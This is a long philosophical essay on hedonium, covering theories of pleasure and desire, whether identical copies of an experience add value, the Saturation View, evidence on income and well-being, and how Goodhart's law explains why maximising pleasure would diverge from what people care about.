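How much this adds depends on what the subject has to want. Heathwood quotes Richard Brandt, an earlier philosopher, for whom a pleasant experience makes a person want it to continue. On that view, a process with no grasp of the future could not feel pleasure. William Alston, whom Heathwood also quotes, required only that the person would rather have the experience than not, at that moment, because of how it feels. Heathwood's own notion of desire is similarly undemanding, since to desire something is just to favour it, to give it a mental "thumbs up". Other philosophers explain sensory pleasure as liking a sensation. Heathwood points out that liking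 something involves believing that it is the case, so on their account hedonium would need beliefs as well.

The desire theory also brings hedonism closer to the rival view that the good is getting what one wants. A hedonist who accepts Heathwood's theory would value matter that strongly wants to be in the state it is in, and so would many preference utilitarians.

### How demanding a desire is

A designer needs to know what a system must have in order to favour something. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of desire to see which artificial systems could have desires. On one popular theory, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Theories of this kind don't require any particular biological structure, and on them even a simple program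 that learns from rewards might have beliefs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are programs built around a language model, with written records of memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. These conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the goal, and on several theories that is enough for the agent to have a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that such agents can have wellbeing even if they are not phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be them.

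This makes the wanting seem easy to produce, but it does not do the same for sensory pleasure. Heathwood explains what makes a sensation pleasant, but not the sensation itself. An agent that planned parties without feeling anything would have desires but no sensory pleasure. A hedonist who values only felt pleasure would gain nothing by filling a galaxy with such agents.

Stalnaker's theory also limits what the builder can remove. Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI leaves out executive function because its blissful minds never have to choose anything. But if a desire is a disposition to act, a process that could do nothing to keep its bliss may not want it, and on Heathwood's theory it would then feel no pleasure. The builder would have to include machinery for holding on to the sensation if it began to fade, even though the builder would never let it fade.

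Another theory in the review defines a desire for something as a disposition to feel pleasure when one seems to have got it. Combining this definition with Heathwood's would be circular, because he defines pleasure in terms of desire. Heathwood avoids the circle by leaving desire undefined, which is reasonable in a philosophical analysis but does not tell an engineer what to build.

Some advocates of hedonium picture something much richer than any of these theories seems to require. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, measures the valence of a moment by how much one would prefer to live it again. It suggests that hedonium might look like a universe of devices simulating an enlightened monk at peak bliss. A preference between moments requires somebody who can compare them, though this could be an assessor outside the process. The monk's bliss presumably comes from years of training,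 and it is an open question how much of that history the device would have to contain.

### Armstrong's four Napoleons

In *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raises a different doubt, that a process might go through the same steps as a happy mind without its thoughts being about anything. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for rearranging the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Armstrong agrees that rearranging symbols does not by itself give them meaning, but he thinks Searle drew the wrong conclusion about machines.

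He compares four processes that think exactly the same thoughts:

- Napoleon himself, at the battle of Waterloo
- a robot that has taken Napoleon's place
- a virtual Napoleon in a simulated battle
- a Boltzmann brain, which particles happen to form by pure chance, and which matches Napoleon's thoughts for a day

Searle would say that only the first of these understands anything. Armstrong also counts the robot and the virtual Napoleon, because both can predict what will happen if they order a charge and then find out whether they were right. The Boltzmann brain cannot do this, because there is no battle near it and its actual surroundings, which it knows nothing about, will soon destroy it. We might have no idea what the brain was thinking if Napoleon had never lived.

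The simplest hedonium that Armstrong considers is like the Boltzmann brain. It is a program that has a variable called "My_happiness", set as high as possible, and repeatedly outputs the statement that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the program would run exactly as before, but its output would now describe the worst possible universe instead of the best, because its happiness is only a label.

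Armstrong therefore wants a process whose symbols can sensibly be interpreted in only one way. One test is whether it predicts well, though even a basic prediction, such as that people will die in a battle, shows some understanding. Another is whether the relations among its symbols are so rich that only one interpretation fits. He also looks for features that nobody programmed in. For example, if a process has a symbol for nostalgia, a house like its childhood home should activate that symbol without a rule linking the two.

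Passing these tests takes a lot of computation. In the looped marriage proposal, for example, the builder keeps only a trace of the courtship. Armstrong would ask what makes that trace a memory. An outside observer should be able to work out that it is one even if we relabelled it "spatula", so the process must store, retrieve and use memories. It must do so every time it runs, because a pointer to an unused memory module is just another label.

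Expectation is an even harder case, because a creature that expects things is sometimes right and sometimes surprised. If a builder repeats the same few seconds, each expectation in them is right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. The pleasure of being free to explore raises a similar problem in a universe where other copies occupy all the space.

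Armstrong says he would probably not object to a vast number of richer, more varied agents who were extremely happy. He is unsure "hedonium" is the right word for them.

### Whether happiness has to refer to anything

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the Boltzmann brain is sane. To match Napoleon's thoughts, it must start in his state and receive the same apparent sights and sounds, and it reasons correctly from them. The commenter compared it to mathematicians, who reason correctly about perfect circles even though none exist. Another commenter disliked the analogy, because we study perfect circles to understand real, slightly uneven ones.

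The reader who defended the Boltzmann brain also argued that meaning and feeling are separate topics. In the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory, for instance, a mental representation is conscious if the mind can use it to guide attention, thought and action, and experiences it as happening now, within a world. The theory doesn't require that world to be real. The reader also suspected that an animal could be as happy as a person. Armstrong replied that the minimum should be above the human level, because a mind needs an environment complex enough to give its symbols meaning. He allowed that, alternatively, happiness might not require a high-level agent at all.

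That alternative is a serious gap in his argument. A word can change its meaning while its sound stays the same, but a toothache doesn't stand for anything. If pleasure is a felt quality too, no relabelling could turn it into pain. On Heathwood's theory, the process does have something to refer to, because a desire is about something, but the desire is about a sensation in the same mind. The process can refer to that sensation without a battlefield or a childhood. Armstrong's argument works best against pleasures that depend on a story, such as the joy of an accepted proposal, and a builder could choose simpler ones.

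Another reader suggested filling the universe with wireheaded human brains, arguing that they would surely feel real pleasure and asking why a computer should need to do more. Armstrong replied by asking in what sense these people are not already lobotomised, if they never use their memories and we could lobotomise them without changing anything. But a hedonist needs only pleasure, and a person without memories may still enjoy a warm bath.

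Even if Armstrong is right, he may only have shown that hedonium is less dense with pleasure than people assumed. In the earlier illustration, a happy brain used 20 watts and a stripped-down process produced the same pleasure with 0.02 watts. If giving the process's symbols a meaning took one more watt, its advantage would fall from a thousandfold to about twentyfold, and a maximiser would still prefer it. The advantage would disappear only if the extra power needed were as large as Armstrong's reply to his critic implies.

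The argument also applies to pain. If Armstrong's reasoning is right, dolorium would be as hard to make as hedonium. Bostrom has warned of "mind crime", in which an AI harms people merely by simulating them in terrible situations. By the same reasoning, an AI that predicts someone's agony by printing a sentence about it doesn't hurt anyone.

### What illusionism would change

*illusionists should try to build hedonium* compares people who ask which brain processes "generate" pleasure with a nineteenth-century biologist who believes in a vital force. Told that living things organise and reproduce themselves, the biologist asks which of these abilities produces life, but being alive consists in having them. On this view, once researchers know what happens in a brain when people judge that they are feeling pleasure, and what this makes them notice and do, there is no further ingredient to find.

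One reader objected that this makes illusionism sound milder than it is. The philosopher Keith Frankish, whose work inspired the post, denies that the felt qualities exist and wants to explain why they seem to. If he is right, the project amounts to building the smallest machine that falsely believes it has pleasant feelings. Armstrong's program, with its "My_happiness" variable, looks like a first attempt at one.

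An illusionist can reply that a pleasure involves far more than a belief about oneself, but then somebody has to decide which parts matter. People tend to laugh when pleased and curse when hurt. Many animals do neither, and the post's author does not take this to show that their pleasure is worthless. The author says illusionists must work out which physical features of pleasure make us judge it to be good, and doubts whether anyone can fit such facts into a system of values.

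Illusionism makes hedonium easier in one respect, because on that view there is no hidden fact about whether a machine really feels. But it also leaves the builders with no such fact to determine when they should stop stripping the process down. If pleasure is a cluster of abilities with no sharp boundary, the builders have to choose where to draw the line, and the most efficient design will probably lie just inside it. They would then fill the universe with the most doubtful case of pleasure they were prepared to accept.

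### Whether a million runs make a million experiences

Even if some small process does feel pleasure, the builder's plan to copy it achieves something only if a second copy produces a second experience. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a post on LessWrong, describes a case in which we learn that everyone on Earth lives in a simulation and that 100 identical copies of that simulation are running, with no contact between them. If 99 of them stopped, would billions of people have died, or would nothing have been lost?

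In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two identical experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the moral implications of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. A torturer would also do less wrong, or none, if an exact copy of his victim's brain state already existed somewhere.

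Whether copies add up matters more if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Chance events would then have already produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, we could never cause any pain or pleasure that did not exist anyway. Unification would also mean that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, if it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34.

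He also argues that if identical experiences merged into one, observations would be poor evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 kelvin by mistake. Our reading is good evidence if copies count separately, because correct readings are then far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences merge, each possible experience exists only once, and mistaken readings are as common as correct ones.

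Bostrom found only one philosopher who had explicitly defended Unification, Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff (1990) holds that there is just one person in all conscious life, however many bodies or minds there are. In one of his thought experiments, two identical brains lie on an operating table and a surgeon swaps them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side of the table, although you did not cross it at any moment, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever of them is yours.

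Duplication is the more plausible view, but a hedonium builder could work around Unification. Under Unification only exact duplicates merge, so he would make each pleasant experience once. When he ran out of interesting differences, he could include a slightly different shade of blue in each experience. The result would still be nearly uniform hedonium.

### When one process becomes two

If copies count, the builder needs to know what makes a process a separate copy. Bostrom imagines a computer with copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone draws an imaginary line along the middle of every wire and component, slides a thin insulator in along the line, then pulls the two halves apart. This leaves two computers and, given Duplication, two streams of experience. The imaginary line cannot have created the second stream, and moving apart two halves that are already independent shouldn't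 either, so the second stream appears when the insulator goes in.

No current was crossing the line before the insulator was added. The insulator changes what would happen if someone blocked the upper half of a wire. Before, the current would have flowed round through the lower half, but now it cannot. The halves can now carry out different computations, though they never do.

This bears on two of the shortcuts a maximiser might take. One was to let a thousand minds share 99% of their machinery, with each keeping 1% to itself. In Bostrom's account, an insulated piece of circuitry adds an experience only if it would have produced that experience on its own. If 1% of the machinery is too little to produce an experience alone, on this test the thousand minds do not give a thousand times the pleasure of one.

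The other shortcut is to run a blissful moment once, record it, and play back the recording everywhere else. Armstrong worries that repeated identical runs may amount to no more than playing a recording. Under Bostrom's test they differ, because a second computer would have responded differently to a different input, while a recording would have played on unchanged. If a process must be able to respond to inputs it never receives in order to be conscious, a galaxy of recordings contains no pleasure beyond that of the original run.

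Bostrom also argues that an experience can exist in a fractional amount. He considers a computer whose components follow their rules only with a certain probability, but by luck all give the right output during a run. If the components are almost perfectly reliable, the computer has run the program and the experience occurs. If their outputs are pure chance, it has only mimicked the program. Bostrom proposes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the components become less reliable, because he finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact degree of unreliability. A system might therefore produce 0.85 of an experience. There would be less of the experience, in the sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are, but it would feel no fainter.

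A maximiser could exploit this. If unreliable parts used half the energy and still gave 0.85 of the experience, each joule would produce 1.7 times as much experience. But the figure applies only to runs that happen to carry out the intended computation. With very unreliable parts, most runs would drift into a different one, which might feel like nothing or might be painful.

### Whether each copy adds as much value

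Even if a million copies have a million experiences, someone may deny that the millionth improves the world as much as the first. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill on his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, develops this idea. On this view, each copy feels equally good, but how much it adds to the world's value depends on how many similar experiences exist.

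Most standard theories rule this out. In an imagined world called Variety, a vast number of people live excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would be better for almost all of them and worse for none, so it would make the world better. Replacing everyone in this improved world with copies of the best-off person would not change the number of people at each level of wellbeing. If only those numbers matter, the world of copies is as good as the improved world and better than Variety. To avoid this result, Forethought gives up the assumption that only levels of wellbeing count.

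The draft pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together and a lamp above each point. Each good experience adds current to the lamps above its own point and those nearby. More current always makes the wheel brighter, but by less and less, and no point can exceed a certain brightness. The value of the world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

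A toy version has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. An intensely pleasant experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A cell that receives *x* units has brightness

*x* / (*x* + 1)

Suppose a builder makes only the kind in the middle of the top row, which lights six cells. With 6 units of wellbeing, each cell gets 1 unit and has a brightness of ½, so the total value is 3. With 18 units, each cell gets 3 units and the total is 4.5. Tripling the pleasure raises the value by only half, and no number of copies can bring the total to 6. If the builder instead divides the 18 units equally between that kind and the one in the middle of the bottom row, the total is 5.85. A world that uses every kind can approach a total of 9.

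The real wheel would have enormously many points, and each experience would light only a tiny area. Value would therefore be close to a simple sum until near-duplicates became very common (Forethought refers to experiences that have already occurred millions of times). A few thousand copies of a blissful process would be worth almost as much as on the total view, but a galaxy of them would be worth much less than that view implies. The trick with the shades of blue would also fail, because slightly different experiences light nearly the same spot.

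But the view does not rule out hedonium altogether. In its default form, it applies to experiences rather than lives, so a builder could aim for a vast collection of brief, unconnected blissful experiences, each of a different kind. That would at least require richer processes than a single sensation of warmth, because kinds of experience differ in content and complexity as well as in how they feel.

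A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why brightness should have an upper limit. Value might instead grow logarithmically with the number of copies, ever more slowly but without limit. Enough copies of one kind of experience would then outweigh any fixed amount of variety, though the number needed rises very quickly as variety increases. To match nine kinds of experience with a million copies each, a single kind would need about 10<sup>54</sup> copies. A builder with limited resources would therefore do better to spread them over many kinds, so the case against uniform hedonium requires diminishing returns but not an upper limit.

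Other critics object that the value of what we do now would depend on whether distant aliens have had similar experiences. Forethought accepts some dependence but argues that it is limited, because only very similar experiences affect one another's value. The problem is worse in an infinite universe. If every kind of experience already exists in infinite numbers, each kind seems to contribute as much value as it can already, and nothing we create can add to it. Much the same difficulty led Bostrom to reject Unification.

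*The Reified Referent*, a critical response by someone who prioritises reducing suffering over increasing happiness, warns that valuing variety could widen the range of valence and disturb a tranquil world. Uniform suffering is a further worry. By default the draft treats good and bad experiences alike, so each additional copy of the same agony makes the world worse by less than the one before. A galaxy of uniform dolorium would then be only slightly worse than half a galaxy of it. Bostrom's torturer could again cite the copies of his victim, this time to argue that they make his crime less bad. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

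One way to avoid this problem is to discount copies of pleasure but count every pain in full. In the toy version, 7 units of pain would then outweigh any amount of the bliss that lights six cells, since that bliss's total value always stays below 6.

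## How hedonium differs from what people care about, and why

Suppose the builders of hedonium know what pleasure consists of and have a design that produces as much of it as possible, and suppose every copy counts. The result would still have little in common with the life of, say, a nurse with two children, a bad knee and a half-built garden shed. Hedonium would lack most of what fills her days and would contain the rest only as a feeling.

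### A human life beside a lump of hedonium

A hedonist doesn't object to anything the nurse enjoys, but he judges it differently than she does. To him, a feature of her life may be a means to pleasure, a waste of resources that would produce more pleasure elsewhere, or irrelevant because there would be just as much pleasure without it. The same feature can be a means in her life and a waste in hedonium, because the builder can produce the pleasure in ways she can't.

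| Feature | In the nurse's life | In hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| A body and its needs | Means: she can feel nothing without a body | Cost, apart from the parts that produce the pleasure |
| Food, housing and health | Means: hunger, cold and illness hurt | Cost, beyond power, protection and repair |
| A continuing self with memories | Memory is a means; being the same person from year to year counts for nothing | Cost, unless the pleasure depends on a memory |
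| Particular people she loves | Their company is a means; that it is these people counts for nothing | Cost |
| Projects and achievement | Absorbing work and pride are means; success she never hears of counts for nothing | Cost |
| Variety | Means: she gets bored | Nothing if the process can't get bored; a cost if the second design is less efficient |
| Freedom to act | Means: choosing helps her find what she enjoys | Cost |
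| Contact with a real world | Means: true beliefs help her get what she wants; truth itself counts for nothing | Nothing, or a cost if it takes sensors |

If an elaborate mind turned out to produce the most pleasure per joule, some of the drains on resources in the last column would become means to pleasure again. The hedonist would value them, but only for the pleasure they produced.

The first two rows are the least controversial. *Determinants of Well-Being*, which sets out a causal framework for research on the subject, describes income as raising well-being by letting people buy goods and services that satisfy their needs. A builder of hedonium instead leaves out the needs, including the need to eat.

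The row about loved ones is harder to accept. Suppose somebody replaced the nurse's husband overnight with a man exactly like him but slightly better company, and she never found out. Leaving aside the first husband's fate, a hedonist would count this as a small gain. The nurse would be appalled at the proposal, even if she were told that she would never notice. She wants her own husband, and she wants her daughter to be well, not just to feel that her daughter is well. Much of what people care about concerns other people, their own past, or how a piece of work turns out, and they can have pleasant feelings while all of those go badly. Hedonium would have the pleasant feelings without any of these things.

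Bostrom gives a rough order in which one might add back what hedonium leaves out. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he suggests that raw pleasure might be "the most important single thing" in a very advanced civilisation, and that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried it. He would then add what he calls experience texture, such as the beauty that someone takes pleasure in, followed by activity. Even if machines can do everything better than we can, people could still set themselves arbitrary goals and forbid the shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. Hedonium might include some texture if that took few resources. It would leave out the activity, though it might include the satisfaction of sinking a putt.

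### How much is enough

People also want much less than a builder of hedonium does. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, repeated a story he wasn't sure was true about a tribe that believes the afterlife is like ordinary life, except that the cows give more milk. Bostrom mentions the Land of Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy of endless food and rest, and points out that people with a full fridge and free weekends would hardly call that a fantasy now. They still want more, but each addition makes less difference to them.

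Economists often describe this pattern with a logarithm, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the Wharton School, told Medical Xpress (2021) that two people earning $25,000 and $50,000 should differ in well-being by as much as two people earning $100,000 and $200,000. The second gap is four times as large in dollars, so an extra dollar adds four times as much well-being for somebody earning $25,000 as for somebody earning $100,000.

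Most of the evidence on income and well-being fits a logarithm fairly well. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich countries with poor ones, and rich people with poor people in the same country. They found that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and found no income at which it stops rising. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, came closer to measuring pleasure itself. He used 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults of how they felt during their daily lives. Both their feelings and their overall satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low ones.

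Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had earlier found that day-to-day happiness levels off at an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with Barbara Mellers to reconcile the two results, and concluded that happiness rises with the logarithm of income on average, but flattens above $100,000 among the unhappiest 20% of people. Arslan (2024) objects in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the three took the threshold from Kahneman and Deaton's work instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data, and that their method allows happiness to jump at $100,000.

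*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to study how life satisfaction varies with income, without assuming the shape of the curve. Life satisfaction followed the logarithm of income over much of the range, then stopped rising at household incomes of about £40,000 in the UK and €50,000 in Germany. There was no such plateau in the United States, though the top income band there was "$100,000 or above". The curves adjust for health, home ownership and other factors. Since money helps people stay healthy and buy homes, the curves probably leave out part of the effect of a higher income.

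For his paper *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared his American respondents with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 on a seven-point scale among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. If these groups had incomes of, say, $25,000 and $25 million, the second would be a thousand times the first, or about ten doublings, so each doubling would go with about a fifth of a point. Killingsworth has not shown that the money causes the satisfaction. Nobody could report a thousandfold increase in happiness on a seven-point scale even if it happened, so the scale itself may partly explain why reported satisfaction rises so much less than income.

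Evidence from how people spend their money points less clearly towards satiation. Bostrom recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people several times richer would scarcely need to work. People now work perhaps 25% less and consume far more, partly to keep up with one another. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht, economic growth cannot satisfy both. Such wants never run out, but extra resources, even a second planet's worth of steel, would not make the billionaires better off as a group.

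People also get used to what they have. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* describes the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to drift back towards one's usual level of well-being after a change for better or worse. The drift isn't always complete, since unemployment and marriage can have lasting effects. A builder of hedonium would leave out this kind of adaptation, since running a process whose pleasure faded would waste energy.

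The value of hedonium is linear, so each additional unit adds as much as the last, however much already exists. Expanding from one galaxy to the 20 billion within reach makes the value 20 billion times greater. For someone who values resources logarithmically, each doubling adds the same value, so this expansion is worth about 34 doublings, a few of which happen in an ordinary career. This difference leaves room for bargains between someone with logarithmic values and someone who wants to build hedonium.

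A hedonist can accept that each person's pleasure rises only with the logarithm of their wealth, and still increase total pleasure in proportion to wealth by adding more people. Suppose that a life on $1,000 a year is neutral and that each doubling above that adds 1 hedon. One person with $1,024,000 a year has 10 hedons. If 256 people share the money, each has $4,000 and 2 hedons, so the total is 512, which is close to the best that any division could achieve. If the money doubles, the single person gains only 1 hedon, but the hedonist can instead support 512 people on $4,000 each and reach a total of 1,024. This method doesn't help the nurse, because adding 256 strangers would do nothing for her children.

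### What holds pleasure and the rest together

Despite these differences, the nurse and the hedonist would agree on almost every practical question in her life. Both want her knee to heal and her children to have friends, and both would think she should finish the shed if she is enjoying it.

Pleasure and what people care about usually coincide because of how pleasure evolved. Animals that enjoyed company, rest, and eating when hungry left more descendants than animals that were indifferent to them. We inherited their tastes, so people usually feel good by getting something that helped our ancestors survive and raise young. Someone who cared only about increasing the pleasure in a village would therefore spend her time on food, medicine and weddings.

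In survey data from three countries, Oparina and colleagues found that health and personal relationships were among the strongest predictors of life satisfaction in each country. When they removed 19 measures of health from a standard model of the German data, it explained 24% of the variation in life satisfaction, down from 28%. Life satisfaction is not the same as pleasure, but they report that their main findings also hold for measures of good and bad feelings, such as how often people smile or feel angry.

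People can already get some pleasures without the things that usually accompany them. Diet drinks provide sweetness without the calories, and heroin can make someone feel as if they have had a great success when nothing has gone right. These shortcuts are crude and usually harm the user physically later, so even a committed hedonist has reason to recommend friendship instead. An optimiser that can produce pleasure directly has no such reason, so it leaves out friendship and everything else that used to come with pleasure.

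Economists know a general version of this failure as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways this happens. One of them, metric manipulation, fits the hedonium builder closely. For example, a teacher wants her pupils to learn, and test scores are a good sign of learning as long as learning is what raises them. If she changes the scores herself, they rise without her pupils learning anything.

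Even mild pleasure can be unrelated to how a person's life is going. Suppose a lonely man has an implant that keeps him mildly content. He feels no better than his neighbour, who has a family and a job he likes. But a visitor who judged the man's life by his mood would get it badly wrong, because the implant would keep him content whatever happened to him.

### Where moral theories part company

The hedonist and the nurse are a small example of a pattern that also occurs among whole moral theories. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, quoting at length from *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018) by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander calls the range of familiar cases "Mediocristan", a word he takes from the writer Nassim Taleb. In these cases it hardly matters which moral theory a person holds. Utilitarians,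 religious believers and people who follow strict rules all think stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Alexander thinks they agree because everyone learned morality from the same cases, and a theory that got them wrong would never have seemed plausible.

The agreement disappears if we follow each theory to its conclusion. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian ends up tiling the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious believer ends up with everyone singing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to railway lines around San Francisco. Several lines share the track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

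Alexander thinks the same thing happens within one person. Someone who has only faced situations where her moral standards agree has never had to choose between them, and her moral sense amounts to following all of them at once. Hedonium satisfies one standard perfectly, pleasure, but directly conflicts with others, so it seems repugnant to her. A future that satisfied one of the other standards and ignored pleasure would seem repugnant to her too.

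He began with happiness, where different measures already diverge. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they ask about positive emotions, and Africa when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. Any of these measures would rank a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain. They give different rankings only when comparing people who are all doing well by some standard.

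Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that positive emotion and meaning never went together. He argues that the most meaningful lives are spent fighting adversity for the sake of an important goal, so every unit of meaning gained is a unit of positive emotion lost. This is too strong, since a severely depressed person may have neither, and many parents of grown-up children would claim a good deal of both. But Guzey is right that "everything else people care about" is not one quantity, and that some of it may conflict with pleasure well before pleasure is maximised.

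### A life four standard deviations up

Alexander came to doubt that "tails coming apart", the phrase in his title, fit the case. The phrase describes how the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm, but still has a pretty strong one. A believer, however, regards a galaxy of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not as the second-best heaven. The arithmetic of correlation shows why Alexander's doubt was justified.

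The phrase comes from *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015). If we plot two correlated qualities against each other, the points usually form an ellipse. Because its ends are rounded, the point furthest to the right is not the highest. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. There might be 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 who are 3 above. (A standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about two thirds of people lie within one of the average.) Probably none of the 10 is outstandingly conscientious, but the 500 may well include someone 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, who will be richer than a typical member of the 10.

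When both qualities follow a bell curve, there is a simple rule for what to expect:

expected score on the second quality = correlation × score on the first

Suppose that across human lives the correlation between pleasure and all other goods taken together is 0.8, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. A life 4 standard deviations above average in pleasure is then expected to be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 standard deviations above average in the other goods. Lives with that much pleasure vary around 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.8²), so about 95% of them will fall between 2 and 4.4 in the other goods.

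This is an excellent life. About one person in 32,000 has that much pleasure, and about one in 1,500 scores 3.2 or more on the other goods. The loss would be small even for the happiest of eight billion people. She might be about 6.3 standard deviations up in pleasure, so her expected score on the other goods would be about 5, which is roughly in the top two thousand. Anyone who chose lives purely for their pleasure would therefore choose very good lives.

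The figure of 0.8 is invented and probably too high. Using every suitable variable in their surveys, Oparina and colleagues could explain about 30% of the variation in life satisfaction, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55. They estimate that this is about half of what anyone could explain, given how much people's answers change when asked again. Adjusting for those changes raises the correlation to about 0.7. With either correlation, the life with 4 standard deviations of pleasure would still be 2 to 3 standard deviations above average in the rest. This is only a rough guide, because the surveys measure satisfaction instead of pleasure and their variables include personality, but it suggests the example doesn't depend on the exact figure.

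None of this applies to hedonium. Suppose that hedonium somehow had 1,000 standard deviations more pleasure than the average person. The rule would predict that it also has 800 standard deviations more friendship, health and achievement, but it has none of these. The correlation came from a population of human lives, produced by evolution and upbringing, in which people got their pleasure mostly from the other goods. Hedonium isn't a life, so it falls outside that population and has no place on the ellipse, even at the far end, and a builder who wanted pleasure would not look for it among lives.

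### Extremal Goodhart

This failure is called extremal Goodhart. A measure that tracks the real goal in ordinary cases stops tracking it when somebody pushes the measure to an extreme. The mild slippage from 4 to 3.2 is instead an example of regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this distinction to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional errors occur within the range of cases we have observed, so we can predict their size and allow for them. Extremal errors occur outside that range and are harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

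Height in basketball shows both. Taller people are better at the game on average, but the best player in the world is rarely the tallest, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, yet a straight line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would predict that he was the greatest player in history.

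Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of one version, a change of regime. If *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal, and *a* is a threshold, then

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at most *a*

*G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is more than *a*

Someone who has only seen cases below the threshold can learn the relationship that holds there perfectly and know nothing about the one that holds above it. The paper's example is wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. If *y* is a very large negative number, a high score above the threshold is disastrous for the goal. The model needs one adjustment for hedonium, because there the regime changes with how the pleasure is produced, regardless of the amount. In practice the method and the amount change together, because no human life could contain as much pleasure per joule as a hedonium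 builder wants.

Pushing a measure too far may be merely useless, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are extremely rare, the cases with the highest scores are mostly good, but if they are more common, the highest scores tend to belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong. Among human lives, discrepancies between pleasure and other goods are modest, since a heroin user still has a body and a past. But some of the things that could be built out of matter would have vast pleasure and nothing else, and an optimiser for pleasure would select those.

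Limited resources make the strong form likely. Suppose three societies have 10, 20 and 40 units of resources, and each spends half on pleasure and half on everything else. Pleasure and the other goods are then perfectly correlated across the societies, but only because some are richer than others. The correlation doesn't show what happens when someone moves a fixed budget from one to the other, so it is no reason to expect that aiming for pleasure would bring more of everything. A builder in the third society who aimed for pleasure would spend all 40 units on it, and the other goods would fall from 20 to nothing.

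Carlsmith states the general argument in its most pessimistic form. If the link between a slightly wrong goal and the right one breaks down completely at the extreme, we should expect a world that fully achieves the wrong goal to have only as much real value as a random arrangement of matter. For hedonium this is almost literally true of everything except the pleasure, since hedonium contains no more friendship than rock does. Carlsmith doesn't regard the general argument as conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the link breaks. For pleasure there is an explanation, which is that the link lasts as long as the most efficient way to produce pleasure is to improve somebody's life.

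People who accept hedonism may diverge in the same way. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, one building hedonium-1 and another hedonium-2. For example, one hedonist may think pleasure is a felt tone, while another thinks it is a sensation that somebody wants. They will agree about human experiences such as warm baths and toothaches. But if the most efficient way to produce the felt tone involves nobody who wants anything, the second hedonist will think a galaxy filled with it contains no pleasure.

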